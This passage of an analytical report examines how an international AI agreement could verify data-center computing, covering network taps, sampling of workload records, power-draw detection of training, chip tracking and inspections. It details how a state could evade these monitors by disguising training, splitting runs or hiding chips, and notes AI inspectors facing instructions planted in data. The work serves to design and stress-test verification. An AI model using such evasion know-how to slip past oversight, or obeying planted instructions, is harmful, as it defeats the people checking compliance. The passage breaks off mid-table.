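*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one way to make and check such records. Neither government would trust a complex chip supplied by the other, so the only parts that both sides rely on are simple optical ones that both can inspect, such as a splitter made by fusing two glass fibres.

In this system, a group of AI servers can communicate with the outside world only through monitored cables. A *network tap* on each cable copies the passing traffic and computes a *hash* of each batch, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data but that doesn't reveal the data. The tap sends the hashes to both the operator and the inspector. The operator recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. The operator also stores the full traffic and writes a manifest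 stating which hashes belong to which job. It can't rewrite the stored traffic later without being detected, because the inspector already holds the hashes.

Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link. The operator has to enter the matching data into a sealed computing facility, which sits inside the operator's data center and has no open connection to the outside. At least three small computer clusters work there in parallel, including one trusted by the inspector, one by the operator and one by a third party.

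Each cluster confirms that the data matches the hashes and then runs the job again. If the record shows a model's answer to a prompt, the cluster gives that model the same prompt and compares the answers. The chips that do the heavy calculation never receive the recorded answer, so they can't fake a match. Other software then checks whether the job follows the rules, for example by confirming that the model is on an approved list.

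An answer leaves the facility only if the clusters agree. If there is no problem, the answer may contain only the hashes the inspector asked about. If there is a problem, it can identify the suspicious data by its hashes. Missing data, or data that doesn't match its hash, counts as a failed check. If a job gives a different result when rerun, or the clusters disagree, the two sides investigate.

Rerunning a job exactly is difficult because chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The draft would have operators log the details that determine the order, such as chip type, software version and the number of requests processed together. One commenter objected that a single unpredictable software component would spoil the comparison, but then largely withdrew the objection for *inference*, the use of a trained model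 to answer requests. Training is harder to rerun because each step starts from the state left by the previous one. To repeat a step, an inspector needs a saved copy of that state, which can be very large.

The operator could avoid rerunning jobs by supplying a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical demonstration that a particular model produced a particular output. The inspector can verify the proof without seeing the model's weights. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) reported that the best methods of producing such proofs for language models were thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. The company thinks such proofs could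 help verify limits on the pace of AI development, but they would not show what else the provider had run on its chips.

### What exists in late 2026

Engineers have built parts of this system but have not deployed it. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures, so its findings should be more informative than a builder's own demonstration.

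The taps must also remove messages hidden in the timing or formatting of network traffic, because hashes alone can't prevent them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a gateway to do this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months, plus relatively cheap parts.

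Inference is currently easier to verify than training. A few hundred chips can serve a model as a closed unit, and inspectors can identify the work from the prompts and answers that cross the unit's boundary. A training run may occupy a whole cluster, so inspectors have to either monitor a much larger boundary or tap the far heavier traffic between chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that, at a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, proving which version of a model is running seemed feasible with current methods. Many of the other approaches discussed were not ready for use at scale, and assurance about training was a direction for future research.

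### How many records to check

If 1% of the records describe prohibited jobs, a random check misses them all with probability 0.99. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 4.9%, so the inspector finds at least one prohibited job with a probability of 95%. The next table shows how many checks the inspector needs for other shares, assuming that it recognises every prohibited job it draws:

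| Prohibited share of records | Checks for 20% detection | Checks for 50% detection | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 23 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 224 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 2,232 | 6,932 | 29,956 |

These numbers hardly depend on the total number of records, so 300 checks work as well among a billion records as among a million. The plutonium store was different because the state needed to empty only ten containers, however many were stored. The same problem arises here if the violation is a fixed number of jobs, because those jobs become a smaller share of the records as the operator's legitimate business grows, and the inspector then needs more checks.

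Sampling also makes slow proofs practical. The draft considers 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. It calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, based on the measured speed of an older proof system on a 13-billion-parameter model. If none fails, the inspector can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, each proof would take about ten times as much computation if the amount keeps growing as it did for the small models.

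A limit of 0.028% still allows almost 5 million prohibited requests a day, but an operator that relied on this margin would soon be caught. If 0.01% of requests broke the rules every day, the 11,000 proofs would expose the operator on the first day with a probability of 67%, and within a week with a probability above 99.9%. A violation that lasts only one day is more likely to escape detection.

The inspector also has to decide what counts as one record. A large training run might appear as a single record among a million while using a tenth of the data center's computing. If the inspector checks 300 records at random, the chance of including the run is 0.03%. The inspector would do better to pick a random chip and a random minute and check what that chip was doing then. Each draw would have a 10% chance of landing on the training run, and 29 draws would find it with 95% probability. Splitting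 the run into many small jobs or merging it into one would not change these odds.

### Conditions for the sample to work

The calculation's first assumption is that the records are complete. Taps at the boundary record what enters and leaves, but a prohibited training run might send out almost nothing until its weights are ready. The draft therefore proposes making it impractical to get the results out. Shielding, filters and deliberate radio noise are meant to keep any leak that bypasses the cables below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending a trillion-parameter model with eight bits per parameter would take about 250 years, though a one-page research result could get out in less than a minute.

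An inspector could look for gaps in the records with instruments that don't depend on the operator's account. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied a meter on a data center's power supply. During large training runs, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls at the same rate, a regular pattern that inference lacks. The rate drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so they adapted a method that sonar operators use to track a tone as its pitch changes.

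In their simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm probability of 1%. They then tried eight ways of disguising the training. The most effective disguise hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the meter still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way over a full day, with a false-alarm probability of 0.1%. At that rate, 1,000 legitimate data centers would produce about one false alarm a day.

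In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. If the same held at full scale, the last section's 29-day run on 100,000 chips would take between 56 and 106 days, giving the inspector more time to find it.

These results are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center, and they found that some other work with a similar rhythm also set off the alarm. They also cite an earlier test by Rahman and Tajdari in which readings from the chips' own sensors identified training with 98% accuracy, but disguise reduced the accuracy to between 43% and 87% for the hardest workloads.

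A different approach is to record what permitted work looks like and treat anything else as suspicious. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested this with a probe on the power supply of a single chip. It covered several ways of evading detection, in particular running training alongside the declared inference. The method depends on a good reference recording, but the recording might leave out some permitted work, or the operator might try to corrupt it.

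The second condition is that the operator labels its jobs honestly or the inspector doesn't rely on the labels. Suppose the inspector spends 270 of its 300 checks on jobs labelled "training". If 1% of the jobs with other labels are prohibited training, the remaining 30 checks have a 26% chance of finding one. The inspector can use labels to direct extra checks, but it needs a large enough random sample from every category. In the draft, the sealed facility also tests the label of each selected job against the data, so the inspector can detect false labels.

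Third, the inspector must be able to recognise a prohibited job when it draws one. Recomputation shows only that a record is accurate, so a second test has to compare the job with the rules. This is easy for a rule such as "run only models on the approved list", but much harder for a rule that bans certain uses of an approved model, because someone or something has to judge what the model's answers were for. The draft suggests using AI inspectors that read the record inside the sealed facility and report only a verdict. These inspectors would have to resist any instructions that an operator had planted in the data.

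Errors by these inspectors limit what sampling can achieve. If a check wrongly flags one legitimate job in 1,000, 300 checks have a 26% chance of raising at least one alarm at a compliant data center. A data center where 0.1% of jobs are prohibited would produce about twice as many alarms. More samples would eventually reveal the difference, but only if the inspector knew the false-alarm rate precisely. For smaller violations, the inspector would do better to improve the check or to investigate each alarm thoroughly enough to distinguish malfunctions from evasion.

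An agreement could make prohibited work easier to recognize by temporarily banning all training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, uses "inference-only verification" for methods that check whether monitored chips are used only to run permitted models. Verifying agreed limits on training is probably harder, but it would let some training continue. Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification.

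The last condition is that the inspector can account for all the chips, since a sample of records can't include jobs from chips the inspector doesn't know about. One of the draft's commenters called chip tracking a minimum requirement, and its author agreed but left the problem aside. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia's tracking tool covers 100,000 chips, about as many as one large data center might hold. At best it locates a chip to within about 20 miles, which could show that the chip has left the country but not which building it is in. The inspector also has to divide its resources between looking for hidden data centers and inspecting declared ones.

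### Choosing sites and jobs together

With many data centers, the inspector samples in two stages, first choosing which sites to inspect and then which records to check at each one. Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 data centers, the deterrence threshold is 0.2, and an inspection of a violating site misses the violation half the time.

If the inspectee can carry out the whole violation at one site, the inspector has to inspect each site with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which takes about 400 inspections per period. If the violation needs ten sites at once, the inspector only has to find it at one of them. With an inspection probability of *p* at each site, all ten escape detection with a probability of about (1 − *p*/2)<sup>10</sup>. This equals 0.8 when *p* = 0.044, so about 44 inspections per period are enough.

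The miss probability of 0.5 is partly the inspector's own choice, because checking more records at a site lowers it. Suppose again that the violation takes place at one site, where it accounts for 1% of the records, and that the inspector recognises every prohibited job it draws. These three plans all reach the threshold:

| Checks per inspected site | Miss probability | Sites inspected per period | Total checks |
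|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.79 | 970 | 22,300 |
| 69 | 0.50 | 400 | 27,600 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 210 | 63,000 |

Checking a few records at almost every site takes the fewest checks. Random sampling has diminishing returns, and Avenhaus and Kilgour's result for two states also favours spreading effort when returns diminish. The second plan takes the least total effort of the three if preparing to inspect a site takes as much effort as about 9 to 190 checks, and the third plan takes the least above that range. Preparation may well take this much effort if inspectors have to travel. If they can send their challenges over a permanent link, they should probably check some records at every data center in every period, and the first stage of the sampling is no longer needed.

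Inspectors would still have to visit some sites to examine the taps, but these visits are easier to plan. Bypassing a tap leaves physical traces, so a visit to check the taps may have a much lower miss probability than a visit to find out what the chips are computing.

*Distributed training*, in which several data centers train one model together, gives the inspector more sites to find but can make the prohibited work at each site harder to detect. The figure of 44 inspections assumes that an inspection is as likely to detect prohibited work at each of the ten sites as it was at the single site. If a developer divides a run of fixed size equally among ten sites, each does a tenth of the work, so the prohibited share of its records falls from 1% to 0.1%. Checking 69 records at one of these sites then has only a 6.7% chance of finding a prohibited job, and the inspector needs about 330 inspections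 instead of 44. With 100 sites, the inspector needs about 320.

Spreading the run therefore does little to help or hurt the developer in this example. The chance of detection depends mainly on the total amount of prohibited work, and the requirement falls to 44 inspections only if using more sites also means doing more prohibited work. Sites may also share a weakness. If a method of hiding has a 50% chance of working at all ten sites and otherwise works at none, the requirement rises only from 44 inspections to 50, but the detection probability cannot exceed 50%.

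The larger effect of distributed training is to lengthen the list of sites the inspector must consider, because a data center too small to train a banned model by itself can now contribute to one. If the list grows from 1,000 sites to 5,000 and a violation still needs ten of them, the inspector needs about 220 inspections instead of 44. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume, pessimistically, that distributed training will work with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification has to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

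Distributed training also creates traffic between sites, which could be evidence against the developer. If both ends have taps, the inspector can check that data leaving one monitored data center arrives at another and doesn't go to unmonitored chips. The volume of traffic would be enormous. Asked about this, the draft's author suggested recording random samples from the optical links without letting the operator know which link was being observed. The author also expected very large data centers to make it unnecessary to spread training over several sites, which is more optimistic than Harack and colleagues' assumption.

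### How much computing is a significant quantity?

The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium has stayed at 8 kilograms since the 1970s, but the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model can fall whenever researchers find a better algorithm.

The banned run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations from the last section kept 100,000 chips busy for 29 days. The same data center could instead spread the run over a year, using about 8% of its capacity. If the inspector checks random chips at random minutes during that year, 37 checks give a 95% chance of detecting the run.

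Now suppose that better algorithms halve the computing needed for the same capability every year. After three years, the run takes about 1% of the data center's annual capacity and the inspector needs roughly 300 checks. That increase is manageable. The more serious problem is that 12,500 chips can now do what once required 100,000, so a hidden collection of chips can be eight times smaller and still matter. A treaty limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would also allow a much more capable model than its negotiators intended, unless they had arranged to lower it.

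There is no agreed starting point either. The draft gives no figure for how much secret training or inference it would take to defeat an agreement to slow AI development, and leaves this as a question for readers. Baker and colleagues concentrate on uses of thousands of chips for several months. At the same speed per chip, 5,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in three months, a sixth of the banned run. After three yearly halvings, the dangerous run would be slightly smaller than this. Baker and colleagues also point out that verifying a limit on operations doesn't show that the limit addresses the risk, which needs a separate analysis.

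Computing is also harder to account for than nuclear material. Stolen plutonium stays missing from the stock, whereas an hour of a chip's time is gone whether the chip was training a model or idle. The inspector can compare the work the chips could have done with the work the operator declared, much like calculating material unaccounted for. But a chip's useful output varies with the job and the skill of the programmers, so an operator could blame inefficiency for the difference. For 100,000 chips, an uncertainty of 5% over a year amounts to 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than half of the banned run.

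*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) tries to bound this gap by calculating the maximum amount of hidden computing that a given record of power use would allow. It treats as an open question how tightly such measurements can constrain an operator trying to evade them. Baker and colleagues likewise consider it an unsolved problem to predict how efficiently a given cluster should be able to run a given job.

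### How soon could it work?

Harack and colleagues give one of the more hopeful assessments. They judge that rules on data-center computing would not be verifiable if states introduced them today, but would be after about five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion even though they assume fast progress in algorithms and efficient distributed training, both of which make verification harder. States would have to install special-purpose verification hardware in data centers and build a shared facility, checked by both sides, for confidential computations. Equipping 1,000 data centers would be much harder than running a pilot on one rack, and nobody knows how much of the equipment will survive attack by a determined government.

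Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could get around both on-chip security features and external devices until research has advanced substantially. In the meantime, they would rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence, which need little new technology. It is unclear how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

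The critics who commented on the draft worried less about the random sampling than about two problems that better sampling would not solve. If operators have to give up their usual software to make every job repeatable, they have a reason to move even legitimate work to unmonitored chips. If the AI inspectors raise too many false alarms, the two sides may get used to ignoring the alarms.

In the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, considers what governments could do before verification tools are ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. Ordinary visits would become useful again, because any running chips in a data center that should be off would violate the agreement, whatever they were computing.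 The shutdown would also stop all the legitimate work in those data centers. Better verification tools would let governments turn the data centers back on, and David thinks having such tools closer to ready would make a treaty less costly and more likely.

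## Dividing effort between declared and undeclared data centers

A state that wants to train a banned model can hide the work among many permitted jobs in a declared data center, or it can build an undeclared one. Network taps and random checks of workload records cover only declared data centers. To find undeclared ones, the inspector has to search for the buildings, the chips or people who know about them, using the same budget that funds the taps and checks.

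Baker and colleagues assume that a rational violator will choose the option least likely to be detected. The chance that a verification system catches a violation is then roughly the chance that its weakest part would catch one.

### The equal-detection rule

Suppose the gain from a violation and the penalty for a detected one are the same at declared and hidden data centers. The inspector spends *x* on declared sites, which gives a detection probability *D*<sub>1</sub>(*x*), and *y* on searching for hidden ones, which gives *D*<sub>2</sub>(*y*).

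If *D*<sub>1</sub> is higher than *D*<sub>2</sub>, the state will build a hidden site, and the extra protection at declared sites achieves nothing. Moving some effort to the search raises the probability that the state actually faces. If *D*<sub>2</sub> is higher, the inspector should move effort the other way. It can no longer improve the plan when

*D*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) = *D*<sub>2</sub>(*y*), with *x* + *y* equal to the budget.

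For example, suppose *D*<sub>1</sub> = 1 − e<sup>−2*x*</sup>, *D*<sub>2</sub> = 1 − e<sup>−0.5*y*</sup> and the budget is 3. These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody has measured either curve for AI, and Listner, Canty and colleagues called the search probability an unsolved problem even for nuclear inspections. In these formulas, searching is assumed to be harder than checking declared sites, so one unit of effort gives an 86% chance of detection at declared sites but only 39% in the search.

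The two probabilities are equal when 2*x* = 0.5*y*, so the inspector should spend four times as much effort on the search as on declared sites. That gives *x* = 0.6, *y* = 2.4 and a detection probability of 1 − e<sup>−1.2</sup>, or 70%, for both.

| Effort at declared sites | Effort on the search | Detection at declared sites | Detection of hidden sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% |
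| 1.50 | 1.50 | 95% | 53% |
| 1.15 | 1.85 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.60 | 2.40 | 70% | 70% |
| 0 | 3.00 | 0% | 78% |

An even split gives a state that builds a hidden site a 47% chance of escaping detection. The split in the third row would be best if violators tossed a coin to decide where to cheat, because inspectors would catch 75% of them on average. Inspectors using that split would catch only 60% of violators that choose deliberately.

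The rule gives most of the money to the less productive method. An inspectorate that judged its departments by violations detected per dollar would probably give most of it to the more productive one, which would make hidden sites more attractive to violators.

Misjudging the search curve does little damage. If searching is only half as effective as the inspector believed, the 0.6 and 2.4 split gives a 45% chance of detecting hidden sites, compared with 49% under the best split. If searching is twice as effective as believed, the lower of the two detection probabilities stays at 70%, compared with 86% under the best split.

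Deterrence may need far less than the full budget. In the running example, with a threshold of 0.2, the inspector needs 0.11 at declared sites and 0.45 for the search, a total of 0.56.

The gain may also be lower at a hidden data center, which costs money to build and conceal and may be too small to finish the model quickly. If these drawbacks reduce the gain from 10 to 5 while the penalty stays at 40, the threshold for hidden sites falls from 0.2 to 0.11, and the total effort needed falls to about 0.35. An inspector without enough effort for full deterrence should equalise the expected value of violating at declared and hidden sites, rather than the detection probabilities.

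A state could also split the work between declared and undeclared data centers. If its risk at each is proportional to the work it does there, as in the IAEA's calculation for strata, splitting doesn't help. In the example, it escapes with a probability of e<sup>−1.2</sup> however it divides the work. But splitting can help if the inspector ignores violations below a certain size. Baker and colleagues point out that two violations, each just under the limit, could add up to one above it. They suggest lowering the limits, for example by half, to leave a margin.

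### Looking for buildings

Large data centers are hard to hide from satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the features analysts look for in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better: a very large building with a flat, pale roof, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators and clusters of big cooling fans. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Analysts can also see construction by comparing images over several months. In two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, the images did not always match what companies had announced.

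The report focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller sites may occupy ordinary buildings in cities and lack these features. Even at a large site, an image can't show the number or type of chips inside.

Heat and electricity use can also help reveal undeclared data centers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists ten methods, including energy monitoring and remote sensing, which uses visual and thermal signatures to find unauthorised data centers and chip factories.

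Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that these clues would expose a careful government. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they expect distributed training to let a state replace one data center of 100,000 chips with 20 of 5,000 each. By their figures, 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A single site with all 100,000 chips would draw about 120 megawatts, well within the range where satellite images work, while each of the 20 smaller sites would be far below that range.

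A state could also put the chips in a building that already uses a lot of power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers worldwide with capacities above 10 megawatts. They also note that a naval reactor can supply tens of megawatts or more without drawing on the public grid. Liquid cooling might reveal some AI chips, but others are air-cooled. Each year's new chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous year's. If that continues for three years, a site with the computing power of those 5,000 chips will need only about 1.5 megawatts.

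Splitting a training run among 20 sites would probably make it less efficient. But Scher and Thiergart argue that even if it cost 30% more, a government set on breaking an agreement could afford it.

A state could put its chips underground, underwater or in what looks like another kind of facility, so Baker and colleagues class satellite and infrared images, and inspections of suspicious buildings, as supplementary methods. They still see some value in making a state hide its chips in these ways. Few companies know how to build underwater data centers, for example, so a state that hired one would give more outsiders a chance to report it.

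Harack and colleagues give satellites and national intelligence a larger role in finding undeclared sites, because these methods work without the inspected state's cooperation and make an incomplete declaration risky. They don't expect the same methods to provide reliable, continuing access to the details of what a rival's data centers compute, so the inspected state has to help verify the work at declared sites.

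### Counting chips

An inspector can use a form of material accountancy to look for hidden data centers whose chips came from declared stock, because those chips will be missing from that stock. This method doesn't detect a prohibited job at a declared data center, since the job leaves the chip count unchanged.

The main reason to track chips instead of searching for buildings is that the number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many buildings the missing chips are in. Suppose a state has 10 million registered chips and secretly moves 100,000 of them, or 1%, to hidden sites. As with workload records, 299 random checks give the inspector a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip, whether the chips are in one building or 200. If the state moves only 5,000, the inspector needs about 6,000 checks for the same chance.

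Scher and Thiergart give two further reasons to track AI chips. First, most data centers had little to do with AI when they wrote. More than 80% of data-center power went to other work, and some of the buildings held classified government networks that no state would want foreigners to enter. Inspectors would be looking for AI chips there anyway, so it is simpler to track the chips. Second, the supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 factories needed to make advanced AI chips. They would still monitor data-center construction, but expect tracking chips to be more reliable.

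Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips at every stage from manufacture to destruction. Inspections would support these checks, perhaps with cameras and identifiers that are hard to copy. Without such identifiers, an operator could pass off one chip as several by moving it around.

Inspectors would need to take particular care with chips reported as broken, because a state could move working ones to hidden sites. If 2% of chips failed each year, a state with 10 million could write off 200,000, twice as many as it needs for the hidden sites in the example. Inspectors would have to see the broken chips or watch their destruction.

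The parties must also agree which chips to count. Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as those made for AI. Excluding these consumer chips would make an agreement easier to carry out, but would let some AI work go unmonitored.

Undeclared chips are a harder problem because sampling the register can't reveal chips that were never on it. Smuggling despite US export controls shows how large this gap can become. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up 10% of the computing power China acquired for training that year.

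In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 totaled between 290,000 and 1.6 million *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of one H100, with a median of 660,000. Documented cases accounted for nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median is estimated smuggling that nobody had documented. At the speed assumed for the 29-day run on 100,000 chips, 660,000 chips working together could finish the banned run in four to five days.

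Export controls are a hard test of chip tracking because investigators had to trace chips through middlemen in other countries without China's help. Under a joint agreement, both governments could place auditors in the chip factories and examine sales records. But an inspector would still not know exactly how many chips each country already had. The range in Epoch AI's estimate is many times the size of a 100,000-chip project.

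*Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives one of the more optimistic estimates. It describes a US–China agreement proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which calculates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The group assumes that a cheating state would use the remaining 1.5% for secret military AI, and that this effort would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

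A state that hid 1.5% of its 10 million chips would have 150,000 hidden chips. If it could use them together, it could complete the banned run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 19 days. So the estimate doesn't show that tracking would stop a state from ever training a model above a fixed limit. It addresses whether tracking could prevent a hidden project from overtaking the monitored ones, which have far more computing power. An agreement can tolerate some missing chips if it aims to prevent overtaking, but not if it depends on no model above the limit existing.

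The decade also depends on how fast algorithms improve and how much the hidden project learns from research elsewhere. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that such agreements would become impossible once a few scattered supercomputers were enough to train dangerous AI.

In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox support its feasibility by citing a figure that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centers that states could declare. This figure is useful for planning an initial count. It is less useful for predicting where chips would go under a ban, because it describes owners who have had little reason to hide them, and inspectors have to plan for owners who do have a reason.

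The 98.5% and 99% figures are shares of chips, not detection probabilities. The equal-detection rule requires the probability of finding a hidden project with a given amount of effort. Sampling the register gives that probability for chips taken from declared stock, but none of these estimates provides it for chips that were never registered.

Governments could also make hidden chips useless without finding them. Baker and colleagues describe chips that slow down unless the inspector regularly confirms that their owner is complying. Hidden chips would not get this confirmation. However, security researchers have repeatedly broken the protections built into commercial chips, and older chips may have to be replaced or put in tamper-proof enclosures. At $30,000 each, replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

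### People who know

A secret project needs staff, and any of them might reveal it. The published list of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 has 287 names, and Baker and colleagues count 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centers.

Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 287 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 76%. With 30, it is 14%, and if careful vetting halves each person's chance of reporting, it falls to 7%. A government can therefore make a report much less likely by keeping the group small, and AI that does more of the engineering will make this easier.

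Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so that they can recognise false ones. Inspectors would also meet staff regularly in person, which would make it harder for a state to silence employees. Rewards and anonymous reporting could encourage people to come forward. In interviews, inspectors would look for inconsistencies between the accounts of staff who might be lying.

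Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective for many kinds of claims. Harack and colleagues think governments could set up such programs fairly quickly, but consider them too unreliable, and too risky for security, for an agreement to rely mainly on them.

National intelligence agencies have an advantage over an international inspectorate here. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. The Institute for Progress recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing. But other countries may find it hard to check an accusation that depends on secret sources.

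Several weak detection methods can add up to a strong one. If, again for illustration, tracking chips has a 40% chance of exposing a hidden project, reports from people who know about it 30%, and satellite images and power data 10% each, the overall chance is 66%, provided that the methods fail independently. Some steps to defeat one method may increase the risk from another, as when a state recruits engineers to tamper with chips and one of them reports it. But a closed military base with its own power supply and a few trusted staff could defeat most of the methods at once. If there were a 20% chance that the state had found a hiding place where all of them failed, the overall chance of exposure would fall to 53%.

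### Asking to look inside

A clue from a satellite or an informant usually isn't proof, so inspectors have to enter the building. In a *challenge inspection*, a treaty member demands access to a site where it suspects a violation, whether or not the other state has declared the site.

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), draw on a database at Uppsala University that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They find that states have not requested formal challenge inspections when the violator's patron was a great power. They give no count of cases, so it is hard to tell how general the pattern is.

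The one-site inspection game would predict this, though. In that game, a visit is worth making only if the chance of a violation is above *k*/(*L* − *a*), which is 2% when the visit's cost, *k*, is 1. If accusing a powerful country's ally raises the cost to 20, the accuser has to be more than 40% sure before it requests a visit, and if the cost is above 50, it will never request one. A violator with a powerful patron can also work out how sure the accuser would have to be.

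Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers. If monitoring showed an unexplained anomaly in computing, the inspectorate would gain the right to inspect without any state having to make an accusation. This resembles inspector leadership, because the parties would commit to a rule before knowing whom it would affect.

They would still have to agree on how large an anomaly must be to trigger an inspection. At the monthly error rates used for the 500 data centers (1% for false alarms and 50% for misses), an inspectorate that monitored 2,000 buildings with high power use would make 240 unnecessary inspections a year. If one of the buildings contained a prohibited project, only about one inspection in 41 would find it. The low success rate might make inspections seem routine and less insulting, but it would give governments a reason to complain about intrusion.

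Some of these buildings will contain legitimate secrets. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each additional assurance about AI may expose strategically valuable information, while limiting the exposure leaves more doubt. Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart, advise governments to keep AI data centers away from sensitive military sites. That helps at declared data centers, but a state that wants to hide chips has good reason to ignore the advice.

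### How large an inspectorate?

According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, or a little over two per facility. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 inspectors.

AI inspections could easily exceed this. With 1,000 data centers, a deterrence threshold of 0.2 and inspections that miss half of all violations, the inspector needed about 400 inspections per period, or 4,800 a year if the period is a month. If a team of four can complete one inspection a week for 40 weeks a year, the inspectorate would need 480 inspectors for declared sites alone. Under the illustrative 0.6 and 2.4 split, a staff of 100 would have only 20 people for declared sites, enough for 200 inspections a year.

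An inspectorate of that size would have to check most declared data centers remotely. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also recommend remote monitoring, because international inspectorates in their data use it eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly. They propose a new organisation that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring. It would visit sites when there was an anomaly or a member state requested it, and would visit the most important sites routinely.

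They also argue that an agreement among many countries should have international inspectors. In the database, 47.4% of inspection arrangements in multilateral treaties use international inspectors, compared with 4.9% in bilateral ones. This supports their view that a central body becomes more useful as membership grows, although just over half of the multilateral arrangements did without one. An agreement between only the United States and China could follow the bilateral pattern. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. A permanent team at each major chip factory could do similar work.

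Recruiting inspectors may be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could afford to close much of this gap. Paying 480 inspectors $1 million each would cost $480 million a year, compared with the single-digit billions of dollars that Rodriguez and Cox give for the initial verification hardware.

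In the database, all ten clauses that forbid interfering with another state's satellites and similar means of surveillance come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a multilateral AI treaty that protected such surveillance would be new and useful. A ban on concealment would also let inspectors treat a disguised data center as a violation before they knew what its chips had computed.

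The proposed monitoring network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns in the use of cloud services, and information that operators volunteer. Operators of hidden data centers would volunteer nothing and would probably avoid public cloud services. If they also generated their own power, only the chip records could set off an automatic trigger. The network could therefore make declared sites much safer but leave hidden ones almost as attractive as before, unless the inspectorate kept enough of its budget for tracking chips and following up reports from people.

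## Whether the threat of detection deters a state that wants an AI lead

In the running example, a violator gains 10 if undetected and loses 40 if caught, so a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it. Those numbers are only illustrative, and a state that hopes to lead the world in AI may see far more to gain. The chance of detection needed to deter a violation, *g*/(*g* + *c*), is 50% if the gain equals the penalty, 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty, and 99% if it is ninety-nine times the penalty.

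### What a covert lead is worth

The gain depends on how long the lead lasts and whether it grows. Suppose the penalty stays at 40 and a lead is worth 1 in its first month. In the second column below, its value stays at 1 a month. In the third, its monthly value grows by 10% each month, perhaps because the leader's AI speeds up its own research.

| Total gain | Duration of a steady lead | Duration of a growing lead | Detection needed |
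|---|---|---|---|
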